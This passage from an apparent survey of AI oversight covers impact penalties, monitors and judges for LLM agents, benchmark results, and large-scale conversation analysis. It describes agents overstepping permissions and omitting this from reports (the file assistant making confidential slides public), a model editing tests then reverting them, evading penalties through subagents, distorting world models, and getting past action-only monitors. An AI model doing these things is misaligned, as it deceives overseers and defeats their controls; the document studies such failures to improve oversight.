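They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that reward players for reaching goals and also record unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each concerned with one subject, such as honesty or fairness. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

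| | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, and a moderate target did not reduce reward. The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the default was whichever action Sonnet 4.5 itself judged to have the fewest violations. In a separate coding test, a stronger agent was instructed to misbehave, and weaker overseers also kept its rate of misbehavior close to the chosen rate.

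The experiment is a limited test of impact measures, though. In AUP, $Q_i$ estimates what the agent could still achieve after an action. In these games, $q_i$ was a language model's opinion of the action, so the method is a form of per-action oversight with an adjustable threshold. A series of steps that each look ordinary to the overseers would accumulate little penalty, whatever situation it led to. The absolute value also makes less sense here than in AUP, because it penalizes an action that every overseer rates above the default as much as one they all rate equally far below it. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

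### How the world is described

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the penalty depends on how finely someone has divided the world into states. Suppose the description of the corridor distinguishes 100 arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can change any arrangement into any other. There are now 604 states, and breaking the vase still makes only the same four unreachable. The undiscounted penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.007, although nothing about the vase has changed.

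Measuring physical change directly is no better. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example in which an AI system's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this would be a far larger impact than killing every human. Chaotic systems such as the weather cause a similar problem on shorter timescales. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that predicts very well would expect almost any action to change the weather, so a strong penalty would stop it from acting at all, and a weak one might permit real damage.

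One reply is to choose the description carefully. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to track billions of coarse quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, on the assumption that a low-impact agent would leave them roughly unchanged. Lindner and colleagues would compare probabilities instead of single outcomes, so that changes due to chance average out. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about them. All of these proposals rely on human judgment, although measuring impact was originally attractive because it seemed to need less of it. Naiff and Goel answer that people agree more about what counts as a big change than about what is good, and that designers can overestimate impact because doing so only makes the agent somewhat less useful.

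### Changes that people want

Almost every useful task changes something. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a kilogram of poison and another produces three kilograms of oxygen, with the same output of product, the agent will choose the poison because it weighs less. Raising the penalty eventually shuts the plant down, but the agent never chooses the oxygen, however large the penalty. The same penalty also discourages welcome side effects, such as a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

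The penalty has to depend on the kind of change, and attainable utility allows for this. Designers could include auxiliary rewards for clean air and water. Poison would make those rewards harder to achieve, but oxygen wouldn't. Turner and colleagues also suggest reusing what an agent has learned from earlier jobs. An agent that has practiced handling vases, cleaning and running machines would then be penalized for anything that made those jobs harder. This seems practical for an assistant with a known range of duties, but it protects only what someone thought to include.

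The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' puzzles, finishing the task ended the run and cut off every auxiliary goal, so the agent never finished if $\lambda$ was above 1. In SafeLife, agents with a large enough weight stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the weight until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may go straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one. Overman and Bayati's controller automates the search, but it has to observe harm before it can adjust.

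### Agents that build other agents

AUP penalizes an agent for changing its own abilities. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent could avoid this penalty by building a second agent to do the work. Suppose the file assistant writes a program that reorganizes the company's records every night. Under stepwise inaction, the nightly changes would happen whether or not the assistant skipped its latest action, so they belong to the baseline and add nothing to the penalty. A rollout might reveal these changes when the assistant first writes the program, but only if the simulator predicts what the program will do.

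According to Naiff and Goel, penalties for gaining ability can fail when an agent acts through a helper, because the helper's abilities don't count as the agent's own. Penalties for losing ability, such as relative reachability, are harder to evade in this way. But an agent that gains enough power through a helper can still do a great deal of damage while keeping its own options open. They add that the helper could be a person whom the agent persuades to do the work.

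The most direct response is to measure the state of the world instead of the agent's abilities, and to compare it with a world in which the agent never acted. The nightly program doesn't exist in that world, so its effects count. But this comparison uses the inaction baseline, which brings back the problem of offsetting. Designers can reduce one of the two problems by accepting more of the other. This choice matters in practice for LLM agents, because they write and run programs as part of ordinary work, and in the attack on Hugging Face some of them took assignments from a coordinating agent.

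### The cost of the calculation

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states. A file system described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the exact measure isn't practical beyond gridworlds. They also used a perfect simulator to find out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

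Approximation has answered much of this objection. The future-tasks agents sampled ten goals at a time, and the SafeLife agents used one auxiliary reward, which raised the computing time from 6 to 8 GPU-hours per run. But approximation is less reliable. In the two-box puzzle, it led to 0.53 side effects per run, while exact calculation led to none. An agent can also exploit an approximate measure. Naiff and Goel note that if the penalty depends on the agent's own model of the world, the agent has an incentive to distort that model until its actions appear harmless.

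### Limiting the number of actions instead

Every method so far requires observing or estimating the state of the world. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, considers this unrealistic for agents that act in the open world, especially where the concern is human extinction. Nobody knows which features of the world would warn of such a catastrophe, and nobody can observe everything. An agent's actions, by contrast, come from a set that its developers defined, and the agent can record each one.

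Osogami therefore proposes to regulate how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. In the simplest version, a sequence of $T$ actions is acceptable if there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. After $T$ actions, the agent must stop or consult a person. Only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, need to count, not each word of the agent's reasoning. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a limit and the evidence for it, and a regulator would decide. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to the whole network of their actions, though Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident.

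The proposal is much easier to enforce than an impact measure, and it suits harms that grow steadily with the length of a run. For an agent like the slipping assistant, one more action adds only a little risk. The proposal is less suited to harms that occur suddenly at a threshold. If every test server has room for 4,999 spare copies, there will be excellent evidence that sequences of 4,999 actions are safe, but the 5,000th copy will still make the backup fail.

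Gathering the evidence also takes many test runs. If 3,000 runs all end well, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. No developer could test every sequence of actions, since an agent with ten possible actions has $10^{19}$ sequences of 19 actions. The evidence would therefore cover only the sequences that agents happened to produce. Osogami intends the rule to slow the spread of autonomous agents.

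Like MONA, the proposal depends on how much counts as one step, and here the developers decide that when they define the actions. Osogami expects a regulator to review these definitions, and agrees that length isn't a direct measure of risk. For example, the two assistants with different archives took the same 50 actions, so any limit on length applies equally to both. A reachability penalty easily distinguishes them if someone can check whether the files are recoverable. Someone can usually check this on a company's own file system, and some judges of LLM agents already inspect the environment after a run. Osogami's argument is strongest for an agent whose actions have effects outside the company's systems, because the company may never find out what they changed.

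## Judging whole runs of LLM agents

To find out whether an assistant's archived files are recoverable, an overseer can inspect the archive or have a program do it. A *monitor* is a program that examines evidence about an agent's run and decides whether to raise a flag. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor and show it the agent's actions, its visible reasoning or both. Their employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies.

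A monitor can read the current tool call, the transcript so far, the finished transcript, or the state that the agent leaves in its environment. Suppose a manager asks the file assistant to email the quarterly slides to the finance mailing list, and mentions that the figures are confidential until Thursday. The email tool can't open private files. The assistant therefore makes the slides readable to anyone with the link, attaches a copy to the email, sends it, and makes the original private again four minutes later. It reports that it has sent the slides. Nobody has noticed that the mailing list still includes the personal address of a contractor who left in the spring. (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) use a similar mailing list as an illustration in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*.)

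| What the monitor reads | What it can show about this run | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The current tool call | The assistant is making a file public | Whether the file is confidential |
| The transcript so far | The manager said the figures were confidential | What the assistant will do next |
| The finished transcript | The file was public for four minutes, and the assistant didn't mention it | Who is on the mailing list |
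| The state left in the environment | The slides went to an address outside the company | That the original was ever public |

The current call alone looks the same as one that publishes a sales brochure. With the transcript so far, a monitor can recognize the mistake in time to block it. The finished transcript also shows how long the exposure lasted, but by then the email has been sent. Someone who inspects the environment finds the contractor's address, which isn't in the transcript, but sees that the slides are private.

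In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks in which one test contradicted the program's correct behavior, and told them not to modify the tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received a forged message that authorized an edit. The model changed the test, then changed it back on its next turn. Here too, the final files showed no sign of the violation, but Zhang's log of file changes recorded it.

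Logs of actions also have limits. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that recent models more often get past monitors that see only their actions.

### Verdicts on finished transcripts

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, test monitors on 1,000 finished transcripts, of which 503 are safe and 497 unsafe. The transcripts average nine turns. The team produced them as follows:

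1. They chose a source of risk, such as a malicious instruction in a web page, a way for the agent to fail, and a kind of harm. They also picked tools from a pool of 2,084.
2. A language model planned the run. Further prompts then generated the user's request, the tool calls, the tools' outputs and the agent's replies.
3. They made safe and unsafe versions from the same plan. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly.
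4. In some runs, they separated the cause from the consequence. The agent might gain a permission in an early episode and misuse it in a later one.
5. Automatic filters removed implausible transcripts, and five members of the team checked all the rest. They corrected 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 165 of the more detailed labels.

The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe runs that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rates in the third column follow from the published precision and recall.

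| | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 23% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 18% | 74.9% |
| AgentDoG, a small model trained on agent transcripts | 89% | 61% | 71.1% |
| Flagging every run | 100% | 100% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.4's F1 of 76.7% means little here, because a monitor that flags every run (last row) scores only ten points lower. About three-quarters of GPT-5.4's mistakes were false alarms. It judged 96% of the long runs with delayed triggers correctly, so the delay between cause and consequence doesn't seem to be its main difficulty. Several guard models, which are trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, tended to miss unsafe runs instead. Qwen3Guard flagged about two of the 497 unsafe runs.

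Even when models recognized an unsafe run, they seldom identified what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 correctly named the source of the risk in 33.6% of unsafe runs, the type of failure in 13.5% and the harm in 30.2%. Three graduate students who labeled 50 of these runs matched the final labels 85%, 67% and 85% of the time. Models did fairly well when a user was openly malicious, but most almost never detected a malicious tool. An overseer who correctly judges a run unsafe but misidentifies the cause may retrain the agent and leave the bad tool in place.

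All the transcripts are synthetic, so it is uncertain how well the scores carry over to real agents. But there is some evidence that the risks in them are realistic. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on another 2,000 transcripts from the same generator, its accuracy on a benchmark of real agent records rose from 81.0% to 87.6%.

### A difference that guard models overlook

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) investigates why guard models do poorly on agents. It distinguishes harmful content, which is visible in the words, from unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits the rest of the run. For example, an agent might pay the right vendor the right amount when the user had only asked it to review the invoice.

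To isolate unsafe tool use, they took 180 pairs of transcripts from a benchmark called TraceSafe. The transcripts in each pair have identical messages and the same final action. They differ only in the schema of the tool that the agent calls, which describes what the tool does and what each input means. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter for a user. The safe version's schema has inputs named "username" and "password", each with a description. In the unsafe version, the inputs are named "u" and "p" and have no descriptions, so the schema doesn't show which one is for the password.

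Jiao and Anderson measured how often a guard model gave the unsafe transcript the higher score. None of the three guards did better than guessing, which would be right half the time. But on 258 pairs that differed in harmful content, the guards were right more than 70% of the time.

The guards' internal states did contain the missing distinction. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text. A suitable weighted sum of one layer's numbers identified the unsafe transcript in up to 94% of the tool pairs for the guards and up to 98% for general-purpose models. As a control, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In the model they checked, the weighted sum ranked the edited transcript higher only 54% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting a poorly written schema.

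These pairs test safety only narrowly, though. The researchers did not rerun the agents after the edits, and a tool that works the same way with renamed inputs would leave the environment in the same state. The unsafe label refers to a hazard in the interface, so an overseer who cares about consequences could reasonably give both transcripts the same verdict.

Jiao and Anderson then trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that converts such a weighted sum into a probability that the whole run is unsafe. The probe uses the internal states of a separate model that reads the transcript, so it doesn't need access to the agent's internal states. The table gives the mean macro-F1 over six benchmarks, where macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs.

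| | Probe trained on part of every benchmark | Probe tested on a benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the strongest open guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Probe combining several layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The improvement from 62.3 to 80.7 seems to come mostly from the training data. The probe was trained on other transcripts from the same benchmarks, while AgentDoG was used as released. When the researchers retrained all of Qwen3-4B's weights on the probe's data, the model scored 84.2, higher than the simple probe. On benchmarks left out of training, the simple probes did about as well as AgentDoG. The Qwen probe's score on ATBench fell from 93.5 to 59.8 without training on it. AgentDoG has an advantage on that benchmark because its training data came from the same generator.

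The probe's clearest advantages are its small size and speed. It has 5,121 trainable parameters and gives a verdict in 40 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard takes 215. The difference in speed matters if a monitor has to reread the transcript before every action.

### Predicting harm from innocent steps

A monitor that judges an agent before it acts can prevent harm, but it has less evidence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows monitors only the steps before the first openly unethical one and tests how well they predict whether such a step is coming. Its 1,000 runs come in pairs that share a task, and one run in each pair has a hidden unethical objective. In one example, a university's assistant publishes admission criteria, adjusts the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses which applicants suit which professors. These steps are all normal, but they set up favoritism toward candidates with ties to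 particular professors.

People scored an F1 of 0.907 on a sample of the runs, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 on the benchmark. Three versions of Qwen3Guard scored between 0.18 and 0.26, far below the 0.667 that a monitor would get by flagging every run. The human score somewhat overstates how well people do, because the team discarded annotators who did very badly, and the rest often disagreed with each other.

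Models in the Qwen3 family did worse when they reasoned at length before answering, with the largest drop from 0.796 to 0.588. Another model classified the reasoning behind the missed cases, and two errors were the most common. The monitors trusted formal procedures too readily, or they judged each step in isolation and lost track of the pattern. The second error is typical of per-action oversight, but a monitor can make it even when it has the whole sequence.

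It's less clear what a high score on this benchmark would mean for real agents. The language model that wrote the unethical runs was given the hidden objective, and a second model rated the steps in those runs about twice as relevant to that objective as the steps in ethical runs. Monitors did better when this rating was higher, so they seem to be detecting signs of a plan. An agent that drifts into harm without a plan, as the slipping assistant does, would leave no such signs.

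### When a flag comes too early

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls within a *harm window*. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when a tool call completes the whole harmful goal. In one of their roughly 6,200 transcripts, a user divides a data theft into ordinary-looking requests:

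- At message 14, the agent drafts an email designed to trick people into giving up their passwords.
- At message 25, it commits to sending the email. It then collects the passwords and logs in.
- At message 67, it commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker.
- At message 68, a tool call sends the data.

The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the user with no evidence of harm, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

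The benchmark covers split-up requests like this one and *prompt injection*, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent inside a tool's output. The table shows results for monitors that use the language model Gemma 4, at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| Monitor | Split-up requests: runs flagged | Split-up requests: first flag in window | Injections: runs flagged | Injections: first flag in window |
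|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the current message and rates the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads the transcript so far and rates the intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| Reads the transcript so far and rates the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | over 99% | 95% |
| Rates quotations that a model has picked from the transcript so far | 93% | 50% | over 99% | 90% |

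The monitor that read one message at a time still flagged 78% of the runs with split-up requests, so most of these runs must contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself, even though the user's requests looked innocent. A fraud spread over separate conversations would be a harder test.

The monitor that rated intent failed on injections because, in the runs the researchers defined as harmless, the agent still reads the malicious instruction but ignores it. The conversation therefore contains the same instruction whether or not the agent obeys, and a monitor that responds to the conversation's content responds to it in both cases. The monitor that rated the agent's current action could tell the two cases apart.

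On split-up requests, monitors lost credit almost entirely because they flagged too early. They often objected to preparatory steps that did no harm yet. Such a flag earns no credit here, but PreAct-Bench would count it as a success. Which standard is better depends on what the flag triggers. An early flag is useful if it only makes an overseer watch more closely, but a company needs better evidence to end the run. Blocking a run early still prevents the harm if the run would have turned harmful, so low timing scores don't mean that harm gets through.

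The exact scores are also uncertain. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds for timing on the same runs they used for evaluation. Setting them on separate runs lowered the scores for split-up requests by about 12 percentage points on average. A language model decided where each of these windows opens, and when another model labeled 40 of the transcripts independently, the two models chose the same message 67.5% of the time. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points.

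Monitors also flagged many users whose request the agent was about to refuse. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 variants of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at some point. In a third of them, the agent refuses at the point where it would first have committed to something harmful, so it never does anything wrong. On most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs. The monitor that rated intent often gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10.

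Whether these are false alarms depends on whether the overseer is judging the user or the agent. The user did ask for something harmful, and the company may want to know about it. But the agent behaved correctly, so an overseer who used these flags to assess the agent's policy would judge it too harshly. Penalizing the agent for them in training could even discourage it from refusing.

### Judges that inspect the environment

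Developers often use fixed rules to check the final state of an environment, for example whether a stolen file exists in a certain folder. Such a rule misses the same theft if the agent uses a different folder or filename. Setia and colleagues created many such variations for agents working in a file system, and the benchmark's rules caught only 8 of 44 confirmed harms.

Setia and colleagues replaced the rules with a language model that has read-only tools and a general definition of harm. This environment judge generates possible ways the agent could have caused harm and looks for evidence of them, without seeing the transcript. They compared it with a transcript judge that had the same model and definition. They tested on a file system and a web browser from DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection of tests for agents, and on recorded runs from OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer.

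| Harms found by | File system | Browser | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 |
| Environment judge only | 11 | 16 | 6 |
| Transcript judge only | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Neither judge | 3 | 1 | 14 |

In the file system and browser environments, the two judges together found 94% of the harms, counting a flag from either judge. The transcript judge alone found 53% and the environment judge alone found 91%, so the environment judge caught almost all of the harms that the pair found. On OS-Harm, the pair found 77%, the transcript judge 67%, and the environment judge 64%.

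Part of this pattern comes from how each benchmark defines harm. In the file system and browser, a separate program confirmed harms by inspecting the environment. On OS-Harm, people read the transcripts and labeled the runs. Each judge did better when the correct answers were based on the same kind of evidence it used. The results are good evidence that the judges complement each other, but weaker evidence about which one a company should choose if it can afford only one.

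The transcript judge missed harms that looked routine in the agent's record. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy, but the transcript showed only that it had saved a card. In 27 of its 31 misses in the file-system and browser tests, the judge's reasons included that the action was authorized, requested or routine.

The environment judge missed harms that left no trace for it to find. Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught were OS-Harm runs in which the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. In another run, the agent deleted documents, but the environment judge couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed because it had no baseline to compare with. An impact measure would have required one. In one case, the environment judge checked before a keylogger had produced any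 output.

A single judge given both the transcript and the tools found no more harms overall than the two separate judges did together. It found 91% in the file system, 91% in the browser and 69% on OS-Harm, compared with 93%, 95% and 77% for the pair, though the first two differences amount to only one or two runs. The single judge could look up the mailing list and also read that the figures were confidential, and it recovered two of the three file-system harms that both separate judges had missed.

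The judges differed much more clearly in how thoroughly they investigated. Over the same 150 OS-Harm runs, and with the same budget, the judge with both sources averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, while the environment judge averaged 24.1. Once the judge had an account of what happened, it did less checking of its own. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the two verdicts separate. They haven't tested whether better instructions would make the judge with both sources check more carefully.

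Because of the extra investigation, the environment judge cost about 1.7 times as much per run on OS-Harm as the judge with both sources. Setia and colleagues propose running it once over a set of tests to learn which routes to harm the fixed rules miss, and then writing new rules for those routes. They don't propose using it to watch agents continuously.

### False alarms when most runs are harmless

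Benchmarks usually contain about as many harmful runs as harmless ones, but in practice harmful runs are much rarer. Let $h$ be the share of runs that are harmful, $r$ the share of harmful runs that a monitor flags, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$\frac{hr}{hr + (1-h)f}.$$

PreAct-Bench gives an example with $h = 0.08$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, where only 44% of flags are correct. The 8% is an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, and harmful runs of an ordinary office assistant are probably much rarer. If one run in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 1% of the same monitor's flags are correct.

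PreAct-Bench counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical runs and at least 70% of its flags would be correct when 8% of runs are unethical. No model tested met both conditions. Gemma 3 27B missed 14% of unethical runs, but only 35% of its flags would be correct. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 came close, with 27% missed and 89% of flags correct. GPT-5.4 missed 31% and raised no false alarms. But zero false alarms in about 500 ethical runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, only about a tenth of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct if one run in a thousand were harmful.

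The same problem affects the two judges tested by Setia and colleagues. Of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the transcript judge flagged 6, and at least one judge flagged 15. The table applies the judges' rates to 10,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Transcript judge | Either judge | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 67 | 77 | 54 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 691 | 1,727 | 576 |
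| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 4% | 9% |

Adding the environment judge finds ten more harmful runs but causes more than a thousand extra false alarms. False alarms would probably be less of a problem in ordinary work, because many of OS-Harm's harmless runs include an attack that the agent resisted. But a company would still need a much lower false-alarm rate before it could let such a judge block runs automatically.

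Setia and colleagues suggest having a person review a run when the judges disagree. On OS-Harm, this would mean reviewing 24 of 147 runs. The judges' shared verdict was wrong in 15% of the remaining runs, while treating a run as harmful whenever either judge flagged it would have been wrong in 20% of all 147. The reviewer should also consider which judge raised the flag. Human labels confirmed harm in 8 of the 9 runs flagged only by the transcript judge, but in 6 of the 15 flagged only by the environment judge. Reviewing only disagreements would miss the 14 harmful runs that both judges labeled safe.

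Developers can also adjust a monitor after looking at its mistakes. AISI revised its monitor for cheating in evaluations several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed using examples of cheating found by hand. AISI treats the number of detected cases as a lower bound.

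## Making aggregate judgments at scale

A company whose file assistant completes a million runs a month can have people read only a few thousand of them carefully. To judge the rest, it has to sample runs, have language models do most of the reading, or test the assistant in simulation. These methods suit different kinds of aggregate harm, and with all of them, errors in judging individual runs carry over into the aggregate judgment.

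### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the company installs a new version of the assistant and the share of harmful runs rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, which means 2,000 more harmful runs a month. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two shares, the number of runs an overseer has to judge from each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[h_1(1-h_1)+h_2(1-h_2)\big]}{(h_2-h_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The calculation gives about 43,000 runs per version, provided the judge never makes a mistake.

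An imperfect judge flags $rh + f(1-h)$ of all runs, where $r$ and $f$ are again the shares of harmful and harmless runs it flags. When harm rises, flags rise by less, and the false alarms add noise.

| Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Flag rate, old version | Flag rate, new version | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00% | 1.20% | 43,000 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 1.30% | 1.45% | 84,000 |
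| 100% | 5% | 5.95% | 6.14% | 247,000 |
| 80% | 5% | 5.75% | 5.90% | 380,000 |

Starting from the last row, a company would gain much more by reducing false alarms to 0.5% than by catching every harmful run.

These figures also assume independent runs. If each customer contributes 20 runs, and harmfulness has a correlation of 0.1 between runs from the same customer, the required number of runs is $1 + 19\times0.1 = 2.9$ times as large. Even the perfect judge would then need about 125,000 runs per version.

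### Events too rare to sample

If harm occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ runs without harm an overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$.

That is a weak assurance about catastrophes, because deployment is usually much larger than testing. Over $N$ future runs, a rate of $3/n$ would produce $3N/n$ catastrophes on average. To lower that to 0.1, a company would need 30 clean test runs for every run it plans to deploy. If the judge catches only a share $r$ of catastrophes, the bound weakens to $3/(rn)$, and nobody knows $r$ for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

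Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test. An ordinary test records only whether a query produced the bad behavior. They estimate the probability that it would, which can be tiny and still informative. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred queries from the same distribution as those expected in deployment.
2. For each query, estimate the probability $p$ of the behavior, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular one.
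3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$.
4. Take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is, and extend the line to rarer queries.

The straight line means that $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behavior with probability $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so two more tenfold increases take it to −2.67 and then −1.78. The worst query in 100,000 is therefore forecast to produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly not have seen the behavior at all.

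When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 in tests of misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their misuse settings, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. They also had Claude choose between a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned action and an acceptable one under various system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average.

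A tenfold margin of error is good for forecasting an event nobody has seen, but wide for deciding whether to release a product. The fit depends on just ten queries, and the experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment brings the same kinds of queries as testing, so the method doesn't cover users who adapt their attacks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, but estimates each query's risk with less computation.

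Applying this to the file assistant would be harder because its "query" is the whole state of the company's files, which someone would have to restore before each repetition. The judge's false alarms also limit how small a risk this method can detect. If a judge wrongly reports harm in one run out of 1,000, repeated runs can't distinguish a situation with a risk of $10^{-6}$ from one with no risk.

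### Summarizing millions of conversations

Sampling tells an overseer how common a known harm is. To find harms that nobody thought to count, Anthropic built a system that groups similar conversations and describes each group. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out identifying details.
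2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and sorts the lists into groups.
3. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The model arranges thousands of groups into a few dozen broad categories.
5. Analysts browse the result, and can color the groups by language, by growth or by how concerning the conversations are.

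Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation, and banned it.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right one of 20 categories. In a similar set about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% to the right one of 18. In a separate check by hand, 96% of conversation summaries were accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there. But a single extreme misuse has no similar conversations to be grouped with, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding one.

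The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how well Clio judges behavior. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published tests covered topics, not judgments of what the model did or how the user felt. It adds that Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, tends to overstate harm. One cause is the instructions for naming groups, which slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior. Another is the way researchers phrase questions. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. It may label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common a behavior is, and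 to use the groups only to see what each category contains.

### Privacy against checking

Clio's privacy protections make such errors harder to find. The system drops groups with too few users, and another model removes descriptions that contain private information. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, as did 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. (For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size, and a small number of staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations.)

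In 2026, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations each, without access to the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that the results were sensitive to the wording of questions, and that errors were hard to catch because no one could read the text. The researchers first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, which they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where people use the model differently.

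Researchers also dispute how private the results are. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published groups, and they identified nobody. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats in a local copy of the system, and they argue that the audit left out the kind of attacker they consider. *Urania* (2025) instead produces summaries that satisfy differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. The same guarantee means that an individual conversation that would alarm an overseer can hardly affect the summary.

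### Summaries of one user's activity

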